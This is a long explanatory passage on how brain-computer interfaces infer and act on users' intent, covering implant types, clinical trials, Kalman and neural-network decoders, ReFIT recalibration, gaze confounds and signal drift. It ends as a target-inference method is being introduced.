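# How AI Systems Infer What a Person Wants From Brain Signals and Act on It

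## What a brain-computer interface infers

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns brain activity into text, speech or commands for a device. Researchers build BCIs mainly for people who have lost movement or speech to a spinal cord injury, a stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Many of these people's brains still produce the activity that used to move a hand or the tongue. The BCI records this activity, an algorithm called a decoder estimates what the person is trying to do, and a cursor, robotic glove or synthetic voice carries it out.

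An electrode records voltages. A BCI has to infer from them what the user wants, such as to click, and it can be wrong. How much it has to infer depends on the kind of BCI. *Consent in flux*, a 2026 paper on the ethics of these devices, sorts them by what the user has to do. An active BCI requires the user to perform a mental task, such as imagining a movement. A reactive BCI presents stimuli, such as flickering squares on a screen, and infers which one the user is attending to. A passive BCI measures ongoing brain activity and requires no voluntary effort, so it is better suited to monitoring fatigue than to steering a wheelchair.

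### One action, once round the loop

In July 2026, surgeons at Huashan Hospital in Shanghai implanted a coin-sized device called NEO in a man surnamed Xu, who had lost the ability to grasp objects after a car accident ten years earlier. It was the first commercial implantation of a BCI that a regulator had approved for sale. Xu told Yicai Global that he can now pick things up and pour water using the implant and its robotic glove (*China's Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants*, 2026). He would like a lighter glove and finer control of the fingers.

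Suppose Xu tries to close his hand to pick up a cup. His injury keeps the signal from reaching his muscles properly, but his motor cortex, the strip of brain that drives voluntary movement, still becomes active. Electrodes on the brain's protective outer covering pick up that activity, and the system decodes it and sends a command to the glove, as China Daily's *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients* (2026) describes.

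*Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Wang, Song et al., 2026) lists three stages of decoding for a typical system that records from the scalp, and the same outline fits many implants. Preprocessing removes noise. Feature extraction reduces the signal to a few informative quantities, such as its power in certain frequency bands. Classification then assigns those quantities to one of the things the user might be attempting, such as "close the hand" or "rest". A decoder for a cursor or a robotic arm often outputs a continuous speed and direction instead of a category.

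Xu sees the glove close. If it closes too late or not far enough, he tries again or tries differently, which changes his brain activity and gives the decoder new input. In this closed-loop use, the user sees the device's output and changes their brain activity in response. Malga and Scholp (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neuroprosthetics*, count feedback as part of the control system because it lets users discover mistakes, clarify the output and steady their performance. They also point out that the decoded signals differ once the user is working with feedback. A decoder fitted to someone who was watching a blank screen therefore receives a somewhat different signal once the cursor begins to move.

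Timing matters too, most of all in conversation, where a delay between the brain activity and the voice can cost the speaker their turn.

The user observes the device's behaviour but usually not the estimate behind it. Xu sees a glove close, and the movement looks the same whether the decoder's evidence was overwhelming or barely enough.

### Where the electrodes sit

An electrode closer to the neurons can pick up more about what they are doing, but putting it there takes more surgery.

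Intracortical recording places electrodes within the cortex, close enough to detect individual neurons firing. One widely used array has 96 electrodes. According to *Brain-computer interface*, a 2026 update for clinicians, surgeons first implanted it in 2004, in a person with an injury high in the spinal cord, which began a long-running series of American trials called BrainGate. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* reports that four men with spinal cord injuries in a University of Pittsburgh trial each have two such arrays in the motor cortex, with 88 or 96 electrodes per array, and two more in the area that handles touch. The company Neuralink uses flexible threads that a robot inserts.

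Electrodes that enter the brain can injure small blood vessels, and surgeons watch for bleeding, stroke and seizures. The best long-term count of adverse events comes from BrainGate, as summarised in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026). The 14 participants had 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious, over 12,203 participant-days of follow-up. About half were skin irritation and similar changes around the incision or the connector, which in this system passes through the scalp. No device-related infection inside the skull or in deep tissue led to a hospital stay, intravenous antibiotics or removal of the implant. These results are fairly reassuring, though they come from a small group using one platform.

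Electrocorticography (ECoG) records from the brain's surface. Each electrode picks up the pooled activity of a large population of neurons, a coarser signal that is still detailed enough to decode speech. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, laid thin ECoG arrays over the motor cortex of three people with paralysis and decoded the words and gestures they attempted. Two of the participants used the system to make a full-body avatar speak and gesture at once, according to NIH's *Neuroprosthesis for paralysis enables simultaneous speech and body language* (2026). NEO also sits on the surface, outside the brain's covering. Surface arrays don't puncture the cortex, but Xing and colleagues decline to call them safer. They describe a different set of long-term risks, including concerns carried over from epilepsy surgery such as infection, bleeding and leaks of cerebrospinal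 fluid.

The Stentrode, made by Synchron, is a stent with 16 electrodes that doctors can implant without opening the skull. They thread it through the jugular vein into a large vein beside the motor cortex. The drawbacks are that the signal has to cross the vessel wall and that leaving an object in a vein carries risks. In the first trial, four people received the implant, and scans over 12 months found no blocked vessels, though all four were on anti-clotting drugs for the whole year.

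Electroencephalography (EEG) records brain signals through electrodes on the scalp, so it needs no surgery. The signals are weak and blurred after passing through the skull, and they are mixed with electrical noise from blinks, muscles and nearby equipment. Figures from Wang and colleagues show how uneven the results can be. One EEG system for controlling a soft robotic glove classified the signals of 12 healthy people with 96% accuracy, but those of nine stroke patients, the intended users, with 63%. In another dataset, about 54% of participants could not gain useful control by imagining movements and around 10% could not do so with reactive methods, though everyone could use at least one method.

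When brain signals are poor, designers look for information elsewhere. Synchron has accepted a modest number of electrodes and tries to get more out of them with outside software, including OpenAI models that suggest replies so that a user can pick one instead of spelling it out. Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026), a Chinese report on the company, argues that AI cannot fully make up for what the electrodes fail to collect. AI can produce a plausible output without that information, but the output may be wrong.

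### Who uses them in late 2026

Implants are still rare. In China, about 120 people had lived with one for more than a month by early December 2026, and 14 people had received NEO as a commercial product, according to industry forum figures reported by Yicai Global. The forum estimated that at least several hundred thousand patients were using non-invasive systems. In the United States, the implants that restore control or speech are mostly in trials. Neuralink has had more than 30 participants and received permission in late November to start a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman (2026) notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant itself remains investigational. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists one active study of computer and robotic-arm control, for people with quadriplegia,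 and another of speech. Paradromics (2026), a Texas company, announced in September that the first recipient of its speech implant had talked in real time, and a month later it opened its study to people across the country. Ten people received Synchron's first-generation device, and one of them has used it for over five years, but in November the company paused enrolment for the second generation because of a problem with an internal lead.

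Some people rely on these systems at home. A woman in a Dutch study used a fully implanted ECoG system independently for almost seven years, and for more than three of them it was her only way to start a conversation. According to Xing and colleagues, her use declined after about the sixth year and ended when control became unreliable, although the investigators found no technical fault. A man with ALS speaks through a BrainGate implant, and researchers have followed his home use for two years. Space Daily reported his case in *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026). EEG trials more often involve people who have had a stroke. Of the 174 trials that *Technical system of electroencephalography-based brain–computer interface* tallies, 63 involved stroke, 23 spinal cord injury and 22 ALS.

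Studies in this field usually have few participants. *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* reviewed 112 studies of implanted motor BCIs from 2000 to 2024 and found that 63% had a single participant.

### Three things called intent

Descriptions of BCIs use "intent" to mean several things. China Daily writes that NEO captures a patient's intentions to move, while Malga and Scholp want the output to stay aligned with the user's goal. These are separate estimates, and a system can get one right but another wrong.

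The attempted movement is what the user is trying to do with their own body, such as close the right hand or push the tongue against the teeth. The immediate command is what they want the device to do now, such as close the gripper, move the cursor left or type an "e". The goal is what they want to bring about, such as having a drink.

A brain-computer interface can decode an attempted movement correctly and still infer the wrong goal. For example, a thirsty woman with paralysed arms might try to reach for a cup of water using a robotic arm mounted on her wheelchair. A phone lies a little way behind the cup, in nearly the same direction. The decoder correctly detects her attempt to reach forward. The arm also has a copilot, an AI component that infers the user's goal from the decoded signals and the context and helps to carry it out, like the one that a UCLA team paired with an EEG decoder.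 If the copilot infers that she wants the phone, the arm moves past the cup.

With the phone removed, the cup is the only object the copilot can choose. If the decoder's estimate of her reach is off by thirty degrees, the copilot corrects the path and the gripper still arrives at the cup. This time the system has inferred the wrong movement but the right goal. She sees a successful reach and can't tell from it that the decoder was wrong.

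The command can also fail on its own. With the gripper at the cup, she tries to close her hand, and the decoder correctly recognises the movement. But the interface is still in a menu where that gesture means "go back", so the software retracts the arm.

A system with no copilot doesn't estimate the user's goal. The user steers towards it one command at a time, which is slow and tiring but keeps the choice of goal with the user. A copilot does estimate the goal, and because an immediate goal can serve a larger one, it can get the first right and the second wrong. For example, it might correctly pick the cup but lift it to the woman's mouth when she meant to hand it to a visitor. Designers have to decide how much of the larger purpose a system should infer. The broader the purpose, the less information motor cortex signals are likely to provide, and the more the system must rely on context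 and habit.

The attempted movement, the command and the goal don't always appear together. Reactive BCIs involve no attempted movement. Wang and colleagues describe one that lets a user choose a vehicle's destination by attending to stimuli on a display. It was right 99% of the time in real driving conditions and took about 26 seconds per choice. In this case, the command is nearly the same as the goal. In speech BCIs, the user attempts to move the lips, tongue and larynx, the command is the words, and the goal is whatever the speaker hopes to achieve by saying them.

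### Four kinds of misreading

| Misreading | What happens | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False activation | The system produces an output when the user intended none | She is resting while a visitor talks, and the gripper closes |
| Wrong command | The user intends one command and the system carries out another | She tries to grip the cup, and the arm retracts |
| Wrong goal | The system pursues an end that is not the user's | The arm goes to the phone when she wants the water |
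| Wrong words | The text or speech differs from what the user was trying to say | She tries to say "I'm cold", and the voice says "I'm old" |

The categories can overlap. A wrong letter on a spelling screen is a wrong command, and it becomes a wrong word if nobody corrects it. The system can also miss a command, so that the user tries and nothing happens. A miss is usually obvious and the user can try again, so it is merely frustrating unless the missed command was "stop".

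False activations are a problem because they happen when the user isn't trying to do anything and may not be watching. The harm they do depends on the device. A stray click may open an unwanted window. In systems that stimulate the muscles of people with spinal cord injuries to help them walk, a step at the wrong moment could cause a fall. Malga and Scholp describe algorithms that use ongoing information about the movement to avoid such false positives.

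Counting any of these errors requires someone to know what the user intended. This is easy in a laboratory, where the researcher displays a sentence or lights up a target, the participant copies it, and any difference is an error. The first recipient of the Paradromics implant has moved past such copying tasks. She chose her own words, answered open-ended questions and talked to her grandchildren on a live phone call. Speech BCIs are meant for this kind of conversation, but it provides no known text to check the output against. If the voice had said something fluent and plausible but wrong on that call, only she could have known for certain.

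## How a decoder turns neural activity into commands

A cursor BCI usually decodes velocity, the cursor's speed and direction. It first discards nearly all of the recorded data. In *A High-Performance Neural Prosthesis Enabled by Control Algorithm Design*, Gilja, Nuyujukian and colleagues (2012) recorded from 96 electrodes in the motor cortex of each of two monkeys, sampling every electrode 30,000 times a second. Their software registered a spike, the brief pulse of a neuron firing nearby, whenever the filtered voltage dropped below a threshold, and counted each electrode's spikes in successive 50-millisecond bins. The decoder received only these 96 counts, twenty times a second.

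In *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, Singer-Clark, Hou and colleagues (2025) recorded from 256 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech in a man with ALS. Every 10 milliseconds, they computed a spike count and a measure of signal power for each electrode, 512 numbers in all. Scalp electrodes can't pick out spikes, so EEG designers use signals that change more slowly. In *Learning Residual Kinematic Corrections for Continuous Neural Decoding via Reinforcement Learning*, Li, McShane and colleagues (2026) turned each of 17 scalp channels into a small picture of how its power at frequencies up to 40 Hz changed over time, and gave the stack of pictures to a neural network.

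### From spike counts to a velocity

In a linear decoder, every spike on a given electrode pushes the cursor by a fixed amount in a fixed direction. Electrode 12 might push right and slightly up, electrode 40 hard to the left. The decoder adds up the pushes and combines them with part of the previous velocity:

$$v_t = S\,v_{t-1} + B\,y_t + b$$

Here $v_t$ is the velocity at time step $t$, $y_t$ is the list of spike counts, and $B$ holds the push for each electrode. $S$ carries over part of the last velocity, which smooths the cursor's movement, and $b$ is a constant that can cancel the effect of the neurons' resting activity. To choose $B$, the designer takes recordings labelled with the velocity the user wanted at each moment and finds the pushes that most closely reproduce those labels.

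The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements, gets to a velocity in two steps. It first predicts the velocity without using the new neural data, then corrects the prediction by an amount that depends on how noisy the data are. It rests on two assumptions:

$$v_t = A\,v_{t-1} + w_t, \qquad y_t = C\,v_t + q_t$$

According to the first, the intended velocity resembles the one a moment ago, apart from a random change $w_t$ with variance $W$. According to the second, the neural features depend linearly on the intended velocity, apart from noise $q_t$ with variance $Q$. The prediction step carries the last estimate forward and works out how uncertain the result is:

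$$\hat v_t^- = A\,\hat v_{t-1}, \qquad P_t^- = A\,P_{t-1}A^\top + W$$

The update step then compares the actual neural features with the ones that the prediction implies:

$$K_t = P_t^- C^\top\,(C P_t^- C^\top + Q)^{-1}$$

$$\hat v_t = \hat v_t^- + K_t\,(y_t - C\,\hat v_t^-), \qquad P_t = (I - K_t C)\,P_t^-$$

$P$ is the variance of the estimate, and $K$, the Kalman gain, sets how far the neural data can move it.

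For example, suppose the cursor has been still, so the filter predicts a rightward velocity of 0 cm/s, with a variance of 4. The neural features, already converted into a velocity so that $C$ is 1, give a reading of 3 cm/s. If the reading has a variance of 12, the gain is 4/(4 + 12) = 0.25, and the new estimate is 0 + 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 cm/s. If the reading has a variance of only 1, the gain is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and the same reading gives an estimate of 2.4 cm/s, more than three times as fast. The noisier the signal, the more the estimate depends on the model's assumptions, in this case that a cursor at rest will probably stay at rest.

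Repeated readings still move the estimate, but slowly. Suppose the filter assumes velocity persists, with a random change of variance 1 at each step. In the noisy case, the gain then stays at 0.25. Further readings of 3 cm/s raise the estimate to 1.31 cm/s, then 1.73, and it passes 2.4 only on the sixth reading. With 50-millisecond bins, the estimate takes 300 milliseconds to reach that speed, compared with 50 milliseconds for the cleaner signal.

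The gain depends only on the variances and the two matrices, not on the readings, so it soon settles to a constant. From then on the Kalman filter is a linear decoder of the kind described above, and the assumed noise sets its smoothing and its pushes. The filter makes assumptions about how velocities change and how neurons respond to them, but none about targets or goals.

### What neural networks add

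In a linear decoder, a spike on electrode 12 adds the same amount to the decoded movement whatever the other electrodes record. A neural network can make the spike's effect depend on the rest of the activity, which helps when movement is not a simple sum of each neuron's contribution. Willsey, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control*, used a network to decode finger movements in a 69-year-old man with a spinal cord injury. He controlled three groups of fingers on a virtual hand, with the thumb moving in two dimensions, and hit 76 targets a minute once he was used to the task. When he had to move two groups at once, his neural activity varied in more independent ways than the number of movements would predict. Willsey and colleagues think some neurons may respond to combinations of movements, which a linear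 decoder would represent badly.

Neural networks are harder to adjust while someone is using them, because small updates based on noisy data can make them worse. For the EEG copilot described in *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee, Lee and colleagues at UCLA trained a network to tell four attempted actions apart, froze it, and passed the activity of its last hidden layer to a Kalman filter as if it were a set of spike counts. This kept the network's nonlinear processing while leaving the adapting to the Kalman filter.

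### Why a good score on recordings can mislead

The easiest way to compare decoders is to run them on recorded data and see which best reproduces the labels, but this leaves out how a user would react to the decoder's output. *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model* (Willett, Young and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which a Kalman filter was most accurate on recordings with 150-millisecond bins but worked best in live use with 20-millisecond bins. Longer bins average out more noise, but shorter bins presumably let the user see and correct errors sooner, a benefit that tests on recordings don't measure.

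A decoder with a poor score can also be quite usable, because its user can learn to correct for a consistent error. If a cursor always veers 15 degrees to the left, the user can learn to aim 15 degrees to the right.

Recordings are also little help in choosing the cursor's speed. As Willett and colleagues increased the speed, participants reached the target sooner but took longer to settle on it, so the total time was lowest at an intermediate speed. The best speed depended on the target's size. The team built a simulation of the whole loop, including the user's delayed view of the cursor, and fitted it to three BrainGate participants. Across 134 blocks of trials, it accounted for more than 70% of the variation in each of four performance measures. That is accurate enough for choosing settings, but the team had to refit the simulation for each session because the noise changed so much from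 day to day.

Li and colleagues used a network to decode imagined reaches from the EEG of ten people. When participants watched a flat screen, the network's output had an average correlation of 0.51 with the cued path. A second program then adjusted the decoded velocity and raised the correlation to 0.72. This program never received the EEG, so it had no new information about what the person was imagining. Its inputs were the decoder's output, its own previous correction and the time elapsed in the trial, and its performance dropped significantly without the elapsed time. Some of the improvement may come from undoing consistent decoder errors, as the team intended. But every reach lasted two seconds and went to one of four targets, so a program can also score well by making its output look more like a typical reach. Li and colleagues have not yet tested the correction in live use.

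### Where the labels come from

All of these methods need examples in which researchers already know what the user wanted. With a healthy monkey, they can track the arm and assume that the animal meant to move as it did. A person with paralysis may produce no movement to track, so researchers have to infer the intended movement, as *Neuroprosthetic Decoder Training as Imitation Learning* points out.

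Designers generally label the person's intent by displaying a target, asking the person to try to move the cursor to it, and assuming that the person is aiming at it throughout the trial. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* defines motor intent as the target's position minus the cursor's position, and calls this a heuristic proxy. If the target is 8 cm to the right of the cursor and 6 cm above it, the label is (8, 6), whatever the person was trying to do. This label describes the immediate command rather than the attempted movement behind it, which might involve a hand, a foot or the tongue.

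Singer-Clark and colleagues calibrated their decoder this way while their participant was using it. At first the computer moved the cursor to each target by itself, and he attempted a movement as if he were steering. Every two or three seconds, the software refitted the decoder in the background and measured the angle between the decoder's output and the direction to the target. Guessing would give an average error of 90 degrees. Once the error fell below 80 degrees, the computer began to hand over control, and at 60 degrees it stopped helping. He hit his first target 40 seconds into his first session. The test for handing over control assumes, as the labels do, that he was aiming at the target, so it could not distinguish a bad decoder from a participant who was aiming elsewhere.

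### ReFIT

An initial decoder of this kind is trained on brain activity recorded while a person watches a cursor or moves an arm, so it doesn't account for how that activity changes with feedback. Training on activity from live use would be better, but the only velocities recorded then are the decoder's own outputs, including its mistakes. A new decoder fitted to those outputs would learn to repeat the mistakes.

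Gilja and colleagues got around this with a method called ReFIT, short for "recalibrated feedback intention-trained". A monkey first used an ordinary Kalman filter to move the cursor between targets. The researchers then relabelled the recording by rotating each decoded velocity to point straight at the target, keeping its speed the same. For example, if the decoder produced 3 cm/s to the right and 4 cm/s upwards, a speed of 5 cm/s, and the target was directly to the right, the new label was 5 cm/s to the right. They set the label to zero whenever the cursor was on the target, where the monkey had to hold it for half a second. They then fitted a second decoder to the same neural activity with the corrected labels.

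ReFIT also changes the filter. Neurons in the motor cortex respond to where the cursor is as well as where it should go, so an ordinary velocity decoder can treat a change in position as a command. ReFIT estimates the effect of position and subtracts it.

With these changes, both monkeys reached and held targets in about half the time they needed with the older decoder, and performed 75–85% as well as they did with their own arms. Most of the gain came from stopping on the target more reliably. With the older decoder, they reached the target nearly as soon but tended to overshoot it and need several passes.

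Three years later, *Clinical translation of a high performance neural prosthesis* (Gilja, Pandarinath and colleagues, 2015) compared the two decoders in a woman and a man with ALS. Neither participant knew which decoder was running, and on average both hit targets significantly faster with ReFIT. The man's cursor also changed direction less often with ReFIT. The woman's showed no significant difference in direction changes, but she rated ReFIT as easier. In harder blocks, she reported using mental tricks to keep the cursor's path straight, such as picturing a ruler between the cursor and the target, and the path did not show how much effort this took.

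The relabelling also works with decoders other than the Kalman filter. *Real-time brain-machine interface in non-human primates* reports that the same kind of retraining improved a neural network's performance by 35%. Willsey and colleagues likewise refined their finger decoder by treating decoded movements away from the target as errors. However, *Cortical Decoding of Individual Finger Group Motions Using ReFIT Kalman Filter* reports a smaller benefit for monkeys' finger movements than others had found for reaching, and notes that nobody fully understands why the method helps.

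### When the user is aiming somewhere else

The labels are wrong whenever the user isn't heading straight for the cued target. Suppose the target is on the right, but for two seconds the user tries to move up to inspect something else. Every label in those two seconds points right, so the fitted decoder treats activity in neurons that signal "up" as partly a command to move right. Occasional lapses point in different directions, so they should mostly act as noise across a few hundred trials. But if the user always approaches targets from below, the labels are wrong in the same way each time and the decoder develops a lasting bias.

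One monkey experiment shows why it matters that the assumption is used only in training. Gilja and colleagues had a monkey steer around a barrier to reach a target. It succeeded on 75% of trials with ReFIT and 77% with its own arm, even though the decoder was trained on straight reaches. The decoder could produce a curved path because it had no information about targets during use and followed only the neural activity. If the researchers had relabelled the barrier trials by the same rule, the labels would have pointed straight through the barrier.

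The recording alone doesn't show which labels are wrong. In the human study, Gilja and colleagues excluded one session because the woman told them she hadn't followed the instructions.

ReFIT also takes the user's intended speed from the old decoder without checking it. *Robust Brain-Machine Interface Design Using Optimal Feedback Control Modeling* describes an alternative that also infers the speed, using a model of how someone would steer towards the target. According to *Closed-loop error damping*, the various definitions of intent lead to the same decoding accuracy. This suggests that the choice of definition matters little, but the usual definitions all assume that the user wants the cued target.

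Repeating the procedure does not necessarily help. When Willett and colleagues simulated a user who aimed at every target, five rounds of ReFIT made the cursor steadily slower and smoother, until it was much more so than at the best settings. The same happened when they trained the decoder on the simulated user's true control signal, so bad labels can't be the whole explanation. *Intention estimation in brain-machine interfaces* also found that retraining slowed the decoded movements.

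Outside the laboratory there is no cued target. In *Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain-computer interfaces*, Wilson, Stein and colleagues therefore infer which targets the user was moving towards and retrain the decoder on those.

### The user learns the decoder too

Users learn how the decoder behaves even as designers fit it to them. Gilja and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers shuffled the neurons' identities, so that the decoder's output was unrelated to how the monkey would naturally move its arm. The monkey still learned to control the cursor, using the same neurons and the same mapping every day.

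People may also stop thinking about the movement they started with. In early sessions, Singer-Clark and colleagues asked their participant to imagine using a mouse or a paintbrush, or moving his tongue. In the last session, 468 days after surgery, they recorded his strategy as "intuition", meaning he wasn't thinking about any particular body part.

Both kinds of adaptation are useful, but they can interfere with each other, because each time the designer refits the decoder, some of what the user has learned about it no longer applies. Gilja and colleagues suggest that keeping the decoder consistent from day to day might eventually give better control than their own method of refitting it in each session.

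There is evidence that users' beliefs about the decoder matter a great deal. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, studied two monkeys that could already move a cursor with success rates near 100%. They asked whether the remaining errors were random noise or came from the monkey's mistaken idea of how its neurons moved the cursor. A BCI is well suited to this question because the experimenters know exactly how each spike affects the cursor.

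The monkeys clearly had some such idea, because they must have been predicting the cursor's movement. Information about the cursor's position took 100 milliseconds to influence one monkey's motor cortex and 133 to influence the other's, yet they aimed their commands from the cursor's current position rather than from where they had last seen it. Golub and colleagues therefore looked for a second set of pushes, an internal model, under which the neural activity would look like a series of attempts to go straight to the target. On trials they had not used to fit the model, the commands as interpreted through it missed by much less than the real cursor did. The mismatch between the two sets of pushes explained about 65% of the cursor's errors (70% in one monkey and 59% in the other). On some trials, the cursor wandered even though the monkey's commands, interpreted through its internal model,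 pointed at the target throughout.

To check whether the internal models were flexible enough to explain any data, the researchers scrambled the part of the neural activity that has no effect on the cursor. The cursor's path stayed exactly the same, but the models no longer explained its errors, so they had been capturing real structure in the activity. Like ReFIT, the method assumes that the monkey aims straight at the target, and it can't test this independently. The 65% is therefore best read as the share of errors that a mistaken internal model could account for if the monkeys were always trying to do the task.

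A crooked path may result from the user misunderstanding the decoder, rather than from the decoder misreading the user. The user may be sending commands that would be right for the decoder they imagine. Practice with an unchanging decoder might correct this misunderstanding. Refitting the decoder could also help by moving it closer to what the user expects.

### When the decoder follows the eyes

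A decoder can also pick up activity that has nothing to do with the command. Singer-Clark and colleagues found that speaking briefly disturbed their participant's cursor, which is perhaps unsurprising because his electrodes were in speech cortex. He could see that disturbance, but irrelevant activity is harder to notice when it pushes the decoder toward the correct command.

Eye movements can confound an EEG decoder, because they produce electrical signals that scalp electrodes pick up, and people look where they want the cursor to go. When the target is on the left, the user attempts the "left" action and also looks left, so a network can fit the labels by decoding either one. Relabelling makes the network more likely to decode eye movements, because the labels then point at the target, where the user is also looking. Lee and colleagues warn that a decoder could adapt to eye movements and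 achieve misleadingly high performance. Such a decoder would also tend to move the cursor towards whatever the user looked at, even when the user didn't want it to go there.

To solve this, they trained the network on a task in which gaze was no help. A paralysed participant normally attempted to move his left leg to send the cursor left, his right leg for right and both legs for up, and kept still for down. Healthy participants used their hands and feet. In the special task, the words "Left Leg" could appear at any of eight positions around the screen, such as the upper right. The cursor moved towards the words if the decoder detected a left-leg attempt, and away from them if it detected the opposite action. The participant was then looking to the upper right while attempting a movement that usually meant "left". Over many trials, each action occurred with every direction of gaze, so a network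 that relied on gaze would usually be wrong.

According to the supplement to the published version, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, the prompt stayed on screen for seven seconds even if the cursor reached it sooner. Ending trials when the cursor reached the prompt would have shortened the trials for easily decoded actions and left fewer examples of those actions in the training data.

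The team then tested whether the network's hidden layer still carried information about the prompt's position or the participants' gaze. They decoded the prompt's position correctly 8% of the time, when guessing among eight positions would give 12.5%. Their predictions of where participants were looking, as measured by an eye tracker, were no better than always guessing the average position. These two failed attempts are good evidence that little of this information was left, but a different method might recover some, so Lee and colleagues go slightly too far in saying the result proves that the hidden layer did not represent eye movements. Freezing the network also matters because gaze and target line up again in ordinary use. The Kalman filter keeps adapting during that use, but it can only work with the frozen network's output.

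The task removes the shortcut, but it can't help if the person's EEG doesn't contain a usable movement signal. The UCLA team tried two more people with spinal cord injuries for a day each and could not decode their attempted leg movements well, though other movements might have worked. *Towards unlocking motor control in spinal cord injured* looked for such a signal more directly by comparing trials in which people only looked at a moving target with trials in which they also attempted to move. For the one participant with a spinal cord injury, two classifiers told these apart 52% and 51% of the time. With so few trials, they would have needed 73% and 67% to beat chance.

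## Signal drift and recalibration during use

A decoder that works well one day may work badly two weeks later, even if the decoder and the user's effort haven't changed. The cause is drift, a change over time in the relation between neural signals and intent. The standard remedy is recalibration, in which the user stops what they are doing and returns to cued targets while the software refits the decoder. Intracortical systems often need this every day, so several teams have built systems that recalibrate during ordinary use. These systems have no direct record of what the user intended, so they have to learn from their own guesses, including wrong ones.

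### What drifts, and how fast

Some of the drift starts at the electrodes. The brain moves slightly with every heartbeat and breath, so an electrode can lose one neuron and pick up another. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* also lists changes in the fluid and tissue around the cells, and neurons that switch between active and inactive states. An implanted array can end up recording different signals within days or even a few hours. Over months, scar tissue insulates the electrodes. Malga and Scholp put the usual loss of signal amplitude at 30–50% within 6 to 12 months, but some implants hold up much better. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) followed the man with ALS who controls a cursor from his speech cortex, and found that more than 90% of the electrodes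 on each of his four arrays could still detect regular spiking 19 months after surgery.

The neurons change as well. A neuron's average firing rate can shift within minutes, while which movements it responds to usually changes over days. The user's signals also change with tiredness, practice or a new strategy. The man with ALS at first tried to speak aloud and later switched to mouthing the words silently, which took less effort. After the switch, the same sentence produced slightly different signals.

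Bad control can itself change the signals. Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* that a person whose cursor keeps pulling to one side might push harder against the pull, stop trying for a moment, or push along with it in the hope of triggering the software's automatic correction. These responses are sensible, but they move the neural activity further from what the decoder was fitted to.

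Drift happens at an uneven rate. Pun and colleagues studied a BrainGate participant known as T11, a man with a spinal cord injury, who used one unchanging decoder for 142 days. For about three months, the cursor's direction was off by an average of 27 degrees. After that, the average error was 88 degrees, hardly better than the 90 expected from guessing. Performance briefly recovered on day 93, between these two periods.

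### Baseline shifts and tuning changes

What drift does to the output depends on which part of a neuron's response has changed. A standard description of a motor cortex neuron is the cosine tuning model:

$$x = b_0 + a\cos(\theta_p - \theta)$$

Here $x$ is the firing rate and $\theta$ is the direction the user is trying to move. The neuron fires most when $\theta$ equals its preferred direction $\theta_p$. The strength of the response is $a$, and $b_0$ is the baseline around which the rate varies.

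Suppose a neuron on one electrode prefers rightward movement, and the decoder moves the cursor right by 0.5 cm/s for every spike above a baseline of two per time bin. If the baseline rises to three, the cursor drifts right at 0.5 cm/s whatever the user does. This baseline shift adds a constant error to the output, which the software can remove by subtracting a running average. Now suppose the baseline stays at two but the neuron starts to prefer upward movement. Each attempt to move up now also pushes the cursor right, and an attempt to move right no longer gets the extra push it should. A constant correction can't fix this tuning change, because the error depends on what the user is trying to do.

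Wilson and colleagues measured both kinds in 73 sessions over five years. The participant, known as T5, was a 69-year-old man with a spinal cord injury who had 192 electrodes in the hand area of his motor cortex. For each pair of sessions, they fitted a linear decoder to the earlier one and tested it on the later one.

To measure the baseline shift, Wilson and colleagues divided the constant error in the decoder's output by the strength of the signal when T5 was far from the target and pushing hardest. This ratio averaged 0.12 to 0.24 within a session, but its median was about 0.79 when sessions were one to two weeks apart. At 0.79, if the error pulls left, a full push to the right moves the cursor at about a fifth of its intended speed, and a full push upwards sends it 38 degrees off course. The researchers judge this high enough to make control almost impossible.

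To assess tuning, they compared the decoders' weights, which set how each electrode's signal pushes the decoder's output. Two decoders fitted to different parts of one session had weights about 41 degrees apart, where 0 means the same pattern of weights and 90 means nothing in common. After one to two weeks the angle was 71 degrees. Tuning presumably changes little within a session, so some of that 71 must be noise in the fitting. The decoders' median $R^2$, roughly the share of variation in the intended direction that a decoder accounts for, also fell from 0.39 to 0.21.

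Two of T5's sessions show why the distinction matters. In one, an old decoder scored an $R^2$ of −0.21, which is worse than always guessing the average, and correcting the baseline alone raised it to 0.23. In the other, the old decoder scored about zero even with the baseline corrected. A newly fitted decoder scored 0.53 in that session, so the signals contained plenty of information that the old weights could not extract.

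T5 may be an unusually hard case. Wilson and colleagues cite a study of monkeys in which unchanging linear decoders performed consistently for hundreds of days. ECoG signals also tend to be steadier than intracortical ones. The speech signals that Card and colleagues recorded look steadier than T5's too. On three of the four arrays, patterns of activity during speech had a similarity above 0.6 even when recorded more than 18 months apart, where 1 is identical. T5's 71 degrees corresponds to only 0.33 on the same scale. However, the two figures measure different things, because Card and colleagues compared how much each electrode's signal changed between rest and speech. An electrode could keep responding to speech in general while its response to particular sounds changed.

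### Inferring the targets

Wilson and colleagues' method for inferring targets, PRI-T, builds on an earlier one that relied on clicks. Whenever the user selected something, the earlier method assumed they had been aiming at it for the last few seconds. It left out periods without a click, such as when the user was reading or hovering over a menu. PRI-T uses the whole path of the cursor.

The method uses a hidden Markov model, a standard tool for inferring a sequence of hidden states from noisy observations. Here, the hidden state is the target, and the observations are the cursor's position and velocity. The method has five steps.

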